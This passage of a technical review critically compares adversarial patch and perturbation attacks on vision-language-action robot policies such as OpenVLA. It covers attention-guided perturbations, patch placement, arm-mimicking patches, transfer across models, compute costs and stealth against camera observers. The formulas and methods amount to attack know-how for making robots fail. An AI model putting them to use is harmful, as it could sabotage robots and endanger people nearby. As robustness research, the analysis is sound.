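OpenVLA's encoders are transformers, so they compute attention weights between the squares of the image on the way to producing the tokens. A common way to turn these weights into one score per square is to add up the attention it receives. With aᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ for the weight that token i gives to token j in attention head h (a layer has several heads, each with its own weights), the score is

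sⱼ = Σₕ Σᵢ aᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾

ADVLA uses the encoder's attention map in three ways.

The first multiplies the gradient by the attention scores, so that pixels in high-scoring squares move faster. In the PGD formula given earlier, the attacker has to apply these weights after taking the sign, since the sign discards the gradient's size. No pixel can change by more than ε, so with enough steps the pixels in low-scoring squares can catch up.

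The second is a mask. The attacker keeps the K highest-scoring squares and leaves every other pixel alone:

δ ← M ⊙ δ, where M now marks the chosen squares

ADVLA's masks cover less than 10% of the squares. OpenVLA divides its 224-by-224-pixel input into 256 squares, each 14 pixels wide, so the attacker changes at most 25 of them. Those squares cover up to twice the area of the 50-by-50-pixel patches that Xu and colleagues tested, but the attack changes each pixel by at most 1.6% of the brightness range.

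The third restricts the loss to the set S of top-scoring tokens:

loss = cos( z_S(x), z_S(x + δ) )

The restricted loss differs from the mask because each encoder layer mixes information between tokens, so changing one square can alter the tokens of all the others. Any token may therefore move even though the mask limits which pixels the attacker may change. The restricted loss limits which tokens the attacker tries to move, but without the mask, pixels anywhere in the image could contribute.

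### Failure rates with and without attention

The tests used OpenVLA on the four LIBERO suites, with 500 rollouts per suite. The table gives average failure rates for the unguided attack and the first two uses of attention. Without an attack, the average failure rate is 23.5%.

| Attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255, four iterations | ε = 4/255, six iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 39.2% | 90.7% | 100% |
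| Attention-weighted | 47.4% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Masked to top squares | 39.1% | 91.4% | 100% |

The clean rate is the same as in *OpenVLA*, so it probably comes from there and not from new runs. Xu and colleagues reran the unattacked model and got about 25% on average, although their rate on Goal was six points higher than in *OpenVLA*. That difference is too small to matter for the larger effects here.

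Attention weighting helps most at ε = 2/255, where it adds 8.2 percentage points. The attack success rate rises from about 21% to 31% under Tae and Lee's formula, which discounts failures that happen even without an attack. If the 2,000 rollouts per attack are independent, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 3 points at this level. At ε = 4/255, weighting adds 1.7 points, about the most expected from chance, and with six iterations it has no room to improve the attack.

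The gain at the smaller ε is a little puzzling, because the unguided attack could have made every change that the weighted one made. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one part of the image less does not allow larger changes elsewhere. One possible explanation is that some changes turn the tokens, lowering the cosine, without affecting the robot's action, and that attention weighting happens to favour changes that do affect it. Weighting may also help the optimiser find better changes in only a few steps.

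Masking neither strengthens nor weakens the attack, even though it leaves more than 90% of the squares untouched. The result at ε = 2/255 is the most informative, because a failure rate of 39% is far below 100%. If every square contributed equally and the contributions added up, an attack on a tenth of them should have been much weaker. So either the chosen squares produce most of the effect, or almost any tenth of the image would have been enough.

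### The missing random mask

Comparing the attack with one that masks the same number of randomly chosen squares would separate these two explanations. The ADVLA paper reports no such comparison. Its experiment shows that a sparse attack works, but not that it works because the squares were chosen using the attention map.

The four-input example shows why we can't take this for granted. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the output and may change two of the four inputs by 0.1 each. Changing the two with the largest contributions, x3 and x2, lowers it by 0.15. Changing the two with the largest gradients, x1 and x3, lowers it by 0.3. Changing a random pair lowers it by 0.175 on average. An attention score is not a contribution in this sense, but the example shows that choosing inputs by a reasonable importance score can work worse than choosing them at random.

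Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did run this control on image classifiers in *Patch-Fool*. Their attack overwrites a few squares of the image with optimised pixels, and they chose the squares by attention score, by gradient size or at random. The table shows how often three networks still classified the image correctly after the attack changed one square, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. DeiT-S and DeiT-B are vision transformers, and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which has no attention map.

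| Choice of square | DeiT-S | DeiT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.4% | 24.8% | 31.6% |
| Gradient | 11.7% | 24.7% | 24.0% |
| Attention | 6.3% | 22.1% | – |

Choosing squares by attention worked better than choosing them at random on the transformers, but by less than three points. With two squares, the gap on DeiT-B fell below one point (1.3% against 2.2%), and with four it disappeared. Choosing by gradient made the attack on DeiT-S weaker than choosing at random, but it helped far more on ResNet-50.

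These numbers make the second explanation plausible for ADVLA, since OpenVLA's encoders are also vision transformers and ADVLA changes up to 25 squares, but they don't prove it. Fu and colleagues let the chosen pixels take any value in this comparison, and an attacker with that much freedom can do damage almost anywhere in the image. Under a limit of 8/255, twice ADVLA's larger limit, DeiT-S still classified 67% of images correctly with one square attacked and 28% with four. The choice of squares could matter more when the attack is that weak, but Fu and colleagues chose them by attention in all of those runs, so there is no comparison with squares chosen another way.

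They also found that attention from early layers was generally better for choosing which pixels to change. They explain that in later layers, each token has absorbed information from the rest of the image, so a high score no longer reveals much about the square at that position.

A random control for ADVLA that used 25 scattered squares might disturb more objects at once than the attention mask, which tends to mark the arm, a single connected shape. Comparing the attention mask with both scattered squares and a randomly placed block would show whether the shape or the location matters. The test would work best at ε = 2/255, since at 4/255 nearly every rollout fails and any reasonable mask might look equally effective.

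### A map that does not depend on the instruction

ADVLA's attention map comes from the vision encoder, which processes the image before the model combines it with the instruction. The same frame therefore gives the same map, and the mask covers the same squares, whatever the robot has been told to do. In LIBERO-Goal, the instruction determines whether the bowl or the drawer matters, but the map cannot reflect this.

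The attention map is therefore an indirect attribution for an attacker who wants to know which parts of the image affect the robot's action. It records how the encoder combined parts of the image, but ADVLA does not test whether the language model later used those parts for the action.

ADVLA reports that the map mostly highlights the robot arm. The map could still be a useful guide, because OpenVLA receives no joint angles and has to work out the arm's position from the image. An attack that corrupts this information could ruin any task. (VLA-Hijack exploits the same reliance on the visible arm.) But the arm is also large and present in nearly every frame, so an attacker hardly needs an attention map to find it. In simulation, one could build a mask from the arm's true outline. If that mask worked as well as ADVLA's, the attention scores would have contributed little beyond locating the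 arm.

### The price of a new attack for every frame

ADVLA's attacker has to intercept each camera frame, compute a perturbation and pass the altered image to the model before the policy acts, whereas a printed patch only has to be in view. Xu and colleagues said they used patches because an attacker in the physical world often cannot edit pixels. An attacker who can edit them also has cruder options, such as feeding the policy an old frame. ADVLA's advantage over these is stealth, because a person watching the camera feed would see a normal picture.

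One iteration takes about 0.06 seconds, so six take 0.36 seconds per frame. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) measured OpenVLA at 0.24 seconds per action on an A100 graphics processor. On similar hardware, the attack would lengthen each step to 0.6 seconds and slow the robot from about four actions per second to fewer than two. A simulator waits for the computation to finish, but on a real robot the delay could reveal the attack.

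Each ADVLA iteration is fast, but the attack's total computation time grows with every frame. One UADA patch reportedly takes roughly 15 hours to produce, after which the attacker can use it in any number of rollouts. LIBERO cuts off rollouts after 220 steps on Spatial, 280 on Object, 300 on Goal and 520 on Long. A failed rollout runs to the limit, so with six iterations per frame, ADVLA needs between 79 seconds of computation per rollout on Spatial and 187 on Long. If all 2,000 rollouts failed, the attack would take about 66 hours, longer than producing four UADA patches.

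The 15 hours may also overstate how long a patch takes to optimise. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind UADA, ran a UADA-style optimisation over complete rollouts on a single H100, a newer processor. It took 351 to 783 seconds, depending on the suite. At that speed, a patch takes less total computing time than ADVLA after about five rollouts. However, they do not give failure rates for these patches and ran only 50 iterations, so the patches may be weaker than the original ones.

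EDPA is perhaps the fairer comparison, since it needs the same access to the encoder and also made OpenVLA fail in every rollout. An attacker using EDPA runs 50,000 optimisation steps once and can then reuse the patch. ADVLA therefore takes less computation to spoil a handful of rollouts unnoticed, but more to disrupt a robot for days.

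## Attention maps that choose where to put a printed patch

ADVLA's attacker can pick new squares to change in every frame, but a printed patch stays where it is, so the attacker must choose one place for it. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang and colleagues (not the group behind UADA) use an attention map to choose that place. Unlike ADVLA's map, theirs depends on the instruction.

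### A patch made from the first few frames

The attacker in this scenario sees only the first K frames of a rollout, along with the robot's actions and positions in those frames. K ranges from 10 to 40, while LIBERO allows rollouts of 220 to 520 steps. The attacker uses these K frames to make a single patch, which covers the same part of the image in every later frame.

Wang and colleagues' attack uses the language model's attention weights and the gradients of the predicted movement with respect to the pixels. The attacker therefore needs nearly everything a white-box attacker has, with only the footage limited, although Wang and colleagues describe the access as gray-box.

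The rollout would also be over before the patch was ready. Making a patch at K = 30 took 47 to 53 seconds on an H100, while the 190 steps left on Spatial last about 46 seconds at OpenVLA's 0.24 seconds per action. On a real robot, the attacker would have to target a later repetition of the task. Someone who can film the start of the first attempt can usually film the rest too, so restricting the attacker to the start makes more sense if they have only a short clip.

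### From words to a window

OpenVLA's language model computes how much attention each word of the instruction pays to each of the 16 × 16 image squares. Let A[z, i, j] be the weight that word z gives to the square in row i and column j of the last visible frame, summed over attention heads. The score of a square is its largest weight from any word:

S[i, j] = max_z A[z, i, j]

Taking the maximum preserves a strong link between one word and one square. If "bowl" gives a square a weight of 0.20 and nine other words give it 0.01 each, the maximum is 0.20 but the average is only 0.029. But all words count equally, so a square that "the" attends to strongly scores as highly as one that "bowl" attends to just as strongly. Wang and colleagues also do not say which layer the weights come from, although Fu and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, the layer affects how well attention picks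 a target.

The attacker then slides a window of 3 × 3 squares over the map and keeps the position with the highest total:

(i*, j*) = argmax Σₚ Σ_q S[i + p, j + q], with p and q from 0 to 2

The window measures 42 by 42 pixels, or 3.5% of the image, and has 196 possible positions. Using attention from only the last visible frame worked slightly better than averaging it over all K frames. Average attack success was 81.0% compared with 77.7% at K = 30, and 58.7% compared with 58.0% at K = 10. Both versions use attention, so this comparison cannot show whether attention was needed.

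In simulation, the patch replaces the pixels in the window. If the map works as intended, the patch will often hide the object the robot is supposed to pick up. A plain grey square in the same place might then cause many of the same failures, but Wang and colleagues do not report that control.

### Displaced attention and a sharper path

With the location fixed, the attacker optimises the pixels for two goals. The first is to move the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction. For each noun n and frame t, let fₙₜ be the centre of the noun's attention on the clean image and f̃ₙₜ the centre with the patch. The attacker minimises

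loss_sem = −Σₜ Σₙ ‖ f̃ₙₜ − fₙₜ ‖²

This attack uses the model's attention to choose where to put the patch, and the patch then disturbs that attention. Wang and colleagues treat the shift in attention as a proxy for a change in how the model links words to objects, not as "a direct causal explanation of the model decision". In their example images, the attention peaks move off the named objects, to the background or to areas beside the patch, but this doesn't establish whether the shift causes the robot to fail.

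The second goal is to make the arm's path bend. The attacker samples 100 directions in space, extends the path so far in a straight line along each of them, and fits a smooth curve r through each result. The curvature at any point is

κ = ‖ r′ × r″ ‖ / ‖ r′ ‖³

The attacker keeps the direction d that raises the maximum curvature most and optimises the patch to make the policy's movement ãₜ point that way:

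loss_traj = −Σₜ cos(ãₜ, d)

The total loss gives this term twelve times the weight of the first.

Every candidate extension is straight, so it adds a bend only where it joins the observed path, and that bend is sharpest when the extension turns back. The trajectory term therefore amounts roughly to pushing the arm back the way it came. Huang and colleagues had more success with a direction that they updated as the scene changed, but an attacker who cannot see later frames cannot make those updates. On LIBERO-Long, the patch mostly turned the first movement by 30 to 60 degrees, well short of a reversal.

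Sampling 100 directions instead of 50 raised attack success by at least 15 percentage points, which is hard to explain. The nearest of 50 random directions is on average about 14 degrees from any given target, and the nearest of 100 is about 10 degrees away. A difference of about 4 degrees should hardly matter to a patch that steers this imprecisely. The results may vary a good deal between optimisation runs, in which case the 3.3-point advantage of the last frame is also uncertain.

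### Results in simulation and on a robot

The table shows attack success at K = 30, with 1,000 rollouts per suite. UADA, UPA and TMA serve as baselines.

| Attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | 57.4% | 63.8% | 59.5% | 54.7% | 58.9% |
| UPA | 53.8% | 59.7% | 53.0% | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| TMA | 59.1% | 62.1% | 54.5% | 44.4% | 55.0% |
| Trajectory term only | 60.8% | 78.9% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 64.2% |
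| Attention term only | 63.6% | 72.1% | 59.4% | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Both terms | 73.8% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 86.6% | 81.0% |

Each term adds 14 to 17 points to what the other achieves alone. The baselines also had only 30 frames and 50 optimisation steps, which is why they are much weaker here than in their original tests, where UADA made every rollout fail. Wang and colleagues do not say where they put the baseline patches, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loss with that of the location. The closest match is between UPA and the trajectory term alone, since both are meant to turn the arm. If UPA's patch was somewhere else and the two losses are about equally effective, the attention-based location added about eight points.

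The attack success rates are defined to count every failed rollout, but UADA at K = 10 scored only 12.0% on Long, where OpenVLA fails 46.3% of the time without any patch. A patch is unlikely to improve the robot that much. Wang and colleagues may have included only rollouts that OpenVLA completes without a patch, or they may have used a better version of the model. They do not report success rates without a patch for the simulation. The first explanation would fit their second measure, which compares completion times with and without the patch and so can be computed only when the run without the patch succeeds. In that case, the 81.0% already excludes rollouts that failed without a patch.

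The second measure, which gives partial credit for delay, averaged 89.3% at K = 30. The two averages imply that the rollouts that still succeeded used about 43% of the time they had to spare.

The attack also works on Hume, a VLA with a different architecture, where attack success averaged 84.2% at K = 30. Wang and colleagues optimised new patches on Hume, and did not test whether a patch made for OpenVLA would work on another model.

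JPEG compression and blurring hardly weakened the patches on OpenVLA, where attack success averaged 79.2% and 80.2% respectively. On three of the four suites, however, similar compression nearly disabled the patch that Tae and Lee made for π0. Compression removes fine detail, so a patch that survives it probably works through coarse shapes and colours, or by covering part of the scene. Differences between the two victim models could also explain the contrast.

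For the physical test, Wang and colleagues printed a patch 18 cm wide and mounted it in a real arm's workspace, facing the overhead camera. With 50 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. These drops are far too large to be due to chance, but the test did not include a blank or random print for comparison. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* used both controls in simulation, and success with its optimised patches was well below success with either control.

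The missing control matters because an ordinary object alone can make a policy fail. *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that completed a task with an irrelevant object in one position and failed when only that object was moved. The risky positions formed a connected region of the workspace. A rigid board in such a region could cause a failure regardless of what is printed on it.

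### Attention against a random location

Wang and colleagues compared attention-based and random patch locations only on LIBERO-Goal, where the attention-based locations gave higher attack success across the ten tasks. They leave comparisons with stronger placement rules to future work.

Random placement is a weak baseline because much of a LIBERO image is bare table and background. Any rule that favours the objects in the task would probably beat it. The result shows that using attention is better than using no information about the scene, but it provides little evidence on whether an attacker needs the model's internals to choose a good location.

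Attention maps can also miss a very good location. Tae and Lee put their highly effective patch over the gripper in the wrist-camera image. On one task, they measured the share of attention from the word "bowl" that went to that region. It was 1.7% without the patch, about half the 3.5% expected if attention were spread evenly, and between 28% and 33% with the patch. An attacker who followed the clean attention of "bowl" would have avoided the gripper. Wang and colleagues' rule takes the maximum over all words, so it might still have selected the gripper because of another word.

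### The same patch in different places

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested placement on a larger scale and without attention maps. They laid a 25 cm square patch on the table beneath the first movable object mentioned in the instruction. The patch is part of the simulated scene, so it appears in perspective in both camera views, and the object and the arm hide parts of it.

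They optimised the pixels on FastWAM, a world action model, which is a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. If H stands for FastWAM's internal vectors just before the action output, the attacker maximises their relative change:

‖ H(patched) − H(clean) ‖ / ‖ H(clean) ‖

A second patch used the cosine between the two sets of vectors instead. Liu and colleagues then used both patches unchanged on FastWAM and on four other policies, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT. For the placement test, they moved each patch to three fixed spots on the table, at the lower left, centre and lower right. The results table gives the policies' success rates under the first patch, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Each rate is an average over 400 rollouts across the four LIBERO suites.

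| Policy | No patch | Random pattern, under object | Optimised patch, best fixed spot | Optimised patch, under object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 76.0% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 75.3% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 50.0% | 24.3% |

Putting the patch under the object lowered success by 25 to 45 points more than putting it at the most harmful fixed spot, across all five policies and both patches. On FastWAM, even a random pattern under the object did more harm than the optimised patch anywhere else tested. On the other four policies, the optimised patch at its most harmful fixed spot did more harm than the random pattern under the object, so the pattern matters too. The experiments did not include random patterns at the fixed spots, so they don't show how much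 of the location effect any coloured square would produce.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that Liu and colleagues optimised the patches beneath objects and then moved them without re-optimising them, which puts the fixed spots at a disadvantage. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that disadvantage can be. A patch pasted into the upper-left corner of FastWAM's external camera view cut the policy's success rate on LIBERO from 97.7% to zero. Moving the same patch to the other three corners left success at 93.5% to 95.0%, about what random patterns gave there. Patches optimised separately for each corner reduced success to zero in all four.

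The patch attack on FastWAM works from nearly any location, as long as the attacker optimises the patch for that spot. Lu and colleagues trace this to an attention layer in FastWAM's image encoder, which spreads the disturbance over the whole picture. In the encoder's output, 79% of the squared change lay outside the patch, compared with 1.3% for a random pattern. A patch in a corner can therefore corrupt the features of a bowl at the other end of the table.

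Their patch was large, covering 13% of the external view and 6.5% of the combined input from both cameras. When a patch covered 3.35% of the combined input, the policy still succeeded in 65.6% of rollouts, but at 3.96% it succeeded in only 3.9%. Location might matter more for a patch just below that threshold, but they compared corners only with the full-size patch.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues partly addresses the objection to their placement test. Six LIBERO-Long tasks involve two movable objects, so they moved the patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second, again without changing it. The five policies succeeded in only 10 of 300 rollouts in total. Their patch therefore still works after being moved, unlike the one in *TAPDreamer*. One likely reason is that objects stand in different places in different tasks, so the optimisation had already covered many positions.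 The patch may still depend on having an object on top of it, which could be tested by optimising a separate patch for each fixed spot.

In 253 of the 290 failed rollouts in the same experiment, the robot had already completed its work with the first object. The harm seems to come mainly when the robot handles the object that stands on the patch. As the gripper approaches that object, the patch probably fills much of the wrist camera's view, just when the robot needs that view to grasp. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that a textured ball did more damage in the wrist views than in the overhead view. If so, part of the benefit of placing the patch there may be missing on the OpenVLA version that Wang and colleagues attacked, which has no wrist camera.

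### Task knowledge or attribution

To follow Liu and colleagues' rule, an attacker needs only the instruction and a view of the table. The attacker doesn't need attention weights, gradients or knowledge of which model controls the robot, although making the patch still requires a model to optimise it on. Neither group compared an attention-based location with the position of the named object, so nobody knows whether the attention map improves placement.

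In many LIBERO tasks, the two rules would probably choose nearly the same place. In the clean example images from Wang and colleagues, the attention for words such as "bowl" and "book" peaks on the right objects, but a person could have picked out those objects by reading the instruction. Some tasks, such as opening a drawer, have no movable object to put a patch under, but a person can still tell from the instruction where the robot will act. An attention map would be more useful if a policy relied on something a person would not guess. The gripper region in Tae and Lee's test may be such a case, but there the attention for the object's name pointed elsewhere.

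An attacker could also choose a location by testing how the model responds to changes in the image. *InfraQR* (2026), an attack on vision-language models that read infrared images, slides a plain grey square over positions along the image's edge. It picks the position where the square most reduces the match between the image and its correct description, then optimises the patch there. The search is a form of occlusion and needs only forward passes. Trying all 196 windows on OpenVLA would take about 47 seconds at 0.24 seconds each, roughly as long as Wang and colleagues needed to make the whole patch.

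An occlusion score can differ from the effect an optimised pattern could have in the same place. The attacker could estimate that effect by running a few optimisation steps at several locations and continuing with the most promising one. Fifty steps took Wang and colleagues about 50 seconds, so five steps at each of ten locations would take about as long as making one finished patch.

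## VLA-Hijack: a patch that passes for the robot's arm

A patch under a bowl does its harm when the robot handles the bowl, but the robot's arm matters in every task. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, argue that a VLA must locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. If so, a patch that disrupts this step should work across tasks and even on models the attacker has never had access to. (This group is not the one behind *Patch-Fool*.)

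### The arm-localisation hypothesis

OpenVLA outputs movements relative to where the arm is now, so it needs the position of the gripper as well as that of the object, and without joint angles it can get both only from the image. Along one axis, the hypothesis comes to this:

movement = position of object − position of arm

Suppose the gripper is at 20 cm and the bowl at 30 cm, so the correct movement is 10 cm forward. If the model treats a patch at 45 cm as the gripper, it moves the arm 15 cm backward.

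In example images from Fu and colleagues, the model's attention covers both the arm and the target object. They also note that UADA patches resemble an arm, and that in one test a plain picture of an arm did more harm than optimised patches. None of this shows that the model works out a position for its arm. The one-axis example suggests a more direct test: move the patch from one side of the arm to the other and see whether the error in the movement changes direction. Fu and colleagues report only failure rates, which can be just as high when a patch scrambles the whole scene.

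### Hiding the real arm and adding a false one

The attacker needs white-box access to one model, the surrogate, and optimises a universal patch covering 5% of the image. As in EDPA and ADVLA, the loss contains no actions. One part is meant to erase the real arm from the image tokens, and the other makes the patch's tokens resemble an arm.

For the first part, the attacker takes an attention map S from the last layer of the vision encoder and gives each image token i a weight:

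Wᵢ = 1 + α · (Sᵢ − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

Fu and colleagues set α to 2, so the weights run from 1 for the least attended token to 3 for the most attended. The attacker then minimises the weighted similarity between the clean tokens zᵢ and the patched tokens z̃ᵢ:

loss_suppress = Σᵢ Wᵢ · cos(z̃ᵢ, zᵢ) / Σᵢ Wᵢ

This assumes that the most attended tokens are those of the arm, which would fit ADVLA's arm-centred attention maps.

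The second part uses two descriptions of an arm. One comes from text. The attacker encodes words such as "robot", "arm" and "claw" as vectors e, and compares each token in the set Ω covered by the patch with the k words it most resembles:

loss_text = 1 − (1/|Ω|) Σ_{j∈Ω} (mean of the k largest cos(z̃ⱼ, e))

The other comes from the image. A segmentation model, SAM 3, outlines the arm in a clean frame, and the attacker averages the arm's tokens into a single vector v:

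loss_image = 1 − (1/|Ω|) Σ_{j∈Ω} cos(z̃ⱼ, v)

The total loss is

loss = loss_suppress + λ · loss_inject

where λ is 0.2 and loss_inject switches between the text loss and the image loss every five steps. Fu and colleagues say that using both at once pulls the pixels in conflicting directions. Patches made with both at once caused 66.3% of rollouts to fail on average across four victim models, compared with 74.3% when the losses alternated. Each figure rests on 400 rollouts, and switching every three steps gave only 67.5%, so the benefit of alternating is uncertain.

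The attack works quickly on the surrogate itself. After 30 optimisation steps of 50 smaller updates each, a patch made on the LIBERO-Spatial version of OpenVLA caused every rollout to fail.

### From real images to twelve simulated policies

In the hardest test of transfer, Fu and colleagues made patches on the original OpenVLA with real-robot images from BridgeData V2, then applied them to twelve policies in LIBERO. These were four suite-specific versions each of OpenVLA and two other VLAs, and each policy was tested in 500 rollouts.

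*Learning to Act Anywhere with Task-centric Latent Actions* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced UniVLA, which predicts a short code for the change it should bring about over the next second or so. A small decoder turns the code into movements. CronusVLA, introduced in *Transferring Latent Motion Across Time for Multi-Frame Prediction in Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), combines features from the current frame and several earlier ones. It generates actions by diffusion, gradually removing noise from a random starting point.

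The table gives average failure rates for each family of four policies. TMA on all seven action numbers was the strongest of the eight earlier attacks in this test.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 5.1% | 8.3% | 13.0% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 6.9% | 9.6% | 16.1% |
| Plain picture of an arm | 50.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 23.5% |
| TMA, all seven numbers | 40.5% | 10.4% | 12.2% | 21.0% |
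| VLA-Hijack | 99.8% | 73.5% | 17.8% | 63.7% |

The eight earlier attacks, all versions of UADA, UPA and TMA, averaged between 18.3% and 21.0%. These baselines look weak. In the original tests, UADA patches made on real-robot data caused every rollout to fail on LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal, whereas here the comparable patches caused 36.2% and 28.4% to fail. Differences in optimisation or placement could explain the gap. Even if UADA had caused every rollout to fail on all four OpenVLA policies, its average over the twelve policies would be about 40%, and VLA-Hijack would still lead. But the comparison leaves out EDPA, the most similar earlier attack.

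The picture of an arm comes close to providing the missing test of whether an arm's appearance causes failures. On OpenVLA it did far more harm than noise, which supports the hypothesis, but the effect varied between versions of the model. Two thirds of the rollouts failed on the Spatial version and only 28.8% on the Goal version, where 24.6% failed with noise. The picture had little effect on UniVLA and CronusVLA, although both, like OpenVLA, get a single outside view of the arm and no joint angles, so an arm-like image is not enough to mislead these models.

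### Where transfer fails

VLA-Hijack's results vary widely between victims, which the average doesn't show. UniVLA's Object version failed in every rollout, but its Goal version failed in only 17.8%. When Fu and colleagues made the patch on UniVLA-Object with simulated images, 78.0% of rollouts failed on UniVLA-Goal, so the first patch must have missed a weakness that the second one exploited.

The results on CronusVLA are a bigger problem for the claim of generality. Its four versions failed in 11.4% to 26.2% of rollouts, compared with 4.6% to 14.2% under noise. Patches made on UniVLA did no better, with failure rates of 8.2% to 25.2%. Fu and colleagues report no patch made on CronusVLA itself, so it may be robust to patches in general or only to those made on other models.

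CronusVLA's memory of earlier frames may help. Li and colleagues found that on a real robot, CronusVLA coped better than OpenVLA when something repeatedly blocked the camera, and they suggest that its decoder can rely on whichever frames are intact. But if a patch is in view from the start, no frame is intact. CronusVLA must also still find its arm in the image, if that is true of every VLA.

### What the ablation removed

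To see which loss terms matter, Fu and colleagues removed one at a time and tested the resulting patches on UniVLA. Without the suppression term, the failure rate fell nearly to the level of the baselines. Removing the text loss or the image loss lowered it less. They conclude that the real arm has to disappear from the model's features before a patch can take its place.

But the suppression term covers much more than the arm. Suppose the arm occupies 25 of the 256 image squares, each with the maximum weight of 3, and every other square has a weight of 1. The arm then has 75 of the 306 units of weight, or about a quarter. The rest of the term rewards changes to tokens elsewhere in the image. Removing the whole term therefore also removes most of the pressure to disturb the scene in general, which could explain the drop in transfer.

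Setting α to zero would help separate the two explanations, because the arm would then count no more than the background. Another test would be to suppress only the tokens inside the SAM 3 outline, which the attacker already has. Fu and colleagues report neither test.

VLA-Hijack also doesn't describe a patch made with suppression alone, but it does vary λ, the weight of the false arm. The average failure rate on UniVLA was 74.3% with λ at 0.2, 64.3% at 0.1 and 66.0% at 0.5. The false arm seems to help a little, but most of the effect may come from suppression.

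### Twelve victims with the same vision encoders

Transfer could have a simpler cause. If two policies process images in nearly the same way, a patch that corrupts one policy's image tokens will probably corrupt the other's, whether or not the tokens show an arm.

All twelve victim models started with OpenVLA's two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2. UniVLA inherited them because Bu and colleagues built it on Prismatic-7B, the vision-language model behind OpenVLA, and Li and colleagues used the same pair for CronusVLA. Training on robot data may have caused the copies to diverge, but the three families differ mainly in how they turn features into actions. Since no victim used other encoders, Fu and colleagues' experiments cannot show that the patch transfers because it passes for the robot's arm.

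In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, by comparison, the attacker makes the patch using Prismatic-7B, a model that produces text and does not control a robot arm.

The loss has two parts, neither of which refers to the arm. A vision term combines a contrast loss like EDPA's with the average cosine between clean and patched image tokens. A semantic term targets words for the object in the task, its attributes and its position, such as the name of a landmark beside it. For each word q, the attacker measures how strongly an image token's internal vector h, midway through the language model, points towards that word:

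score(q) = h · w_q

Here w_q is the vector the model uses to score q as its next output word. The attacker lowers these scores, giving most weight to the tokens that scored high in the clean image. This term starts only after 300 steps, once the vision term has moved the tokens well away from their clean directions.

VLA-Hijack also ran the same attack on two vision-language models from outside OpenVLA's family, to test whether being related to OpenVLA matters. The table shows OpenVLA's average success rate on the four LIBERO suites, with patches covering 5% of the image at random locations. Lower rates mean a stronger attack.

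| Patch | Vision encoders of the model used to make it | OpenVLA success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.8% |
| Plain grey | – | 48.2% |
| Random noise | – | 49.0% |
| Made on Prismatic-7B | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 33.2% |
| Made on LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | 43.8% |
| Made on PaliGemma-3B | SigLIP | 48.7% |

LLaVA has the same Llama 2 language model as OpenVLA but a different vision encoder, and the patch made using LLaVA was much weaker than the one made using Prismatic. Transfer thus depends heavily on the vision encoder. On UniVLA, the Prismatic patch lowered the success rate to 46.0%, compared with 67.6% for noise and 93.1% without a patch.

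Switching from simulated to real training images made almost no difference to the patch's effect. OpenVLA succeeded in 32.9% of rollouts under a patch made with real images from BridgeData V2 and in 33.2% under one made with simulated images from LIBERO. Fu and colleagues credit their own patch's success across real and simulated images to the arm, which looks much the same in both. The Prismatic patch also works across both without targeting the arm, so the arm is not needed to explain that result.

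### What shared encoders leave unexplained

The Prismatic attack is weaker than VLA-Hijack. OpenVLA failed in about 67% of rollouts under the Prismatic patch and in nearly all of them under VLA-Hijack. Yet random patches did more harm in the Prismatic tests than in the VLA-Hijack tests, perhaps partly because patches at random locations sometimes hid the objects. A shared ancestor accounts for some transfer, but perhaps not all of it.

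PaliGemma's result also doesn't fit a simple version of the encoder explanation. It uses a SigLIP encoder, like one of OpenVLA's two, yet its patch did no more harm than noise. CronusVLA has both of OpenVLA's encoders and still resists VLA-Hijack, so starting from the same encoder evidently does not guarantee transfer.

Physical Intelligence built π0.5 from PaliGemma, but patches made on PaliGemma still left π0.5 succeeding in at least 92.2% of rollouts, close to the 94.6% under noise. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* attributes this to robot training, which changed much of PaliGemma, and to π0.5 producing actions in many small denoising steps, which smooth out disturbances. The second reason would also apply to CronusVLA, which removes noise in steps too. The change in internal features is the more likely reason, though, because denoising does not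 protect a policy against a patch made on that policy. Tae and Lee's patch defeated π0 almost every time, even though π0 also uses denoising steps.

A UADA patch from OpenVLA harmed π0.5 more than any patch from π0.5's ancestor. With real training images, it lowered π0.5's success rate to 82.9%. OpenVLA and π0.5 don't have the same pair of encoders, so something else must explain the transfer. UADA patches tend to look like arms, and that resemblance could be the reason, but nobody has tested this.

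Lu and colleagues, in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, offer a more general account that doesn't require identical encoders. They compared the visual features of two VLAs on the same images and found that a single linear map A from one model's features to the other's explained about 65% of the variation. If the rest changes little when a patch appears, then

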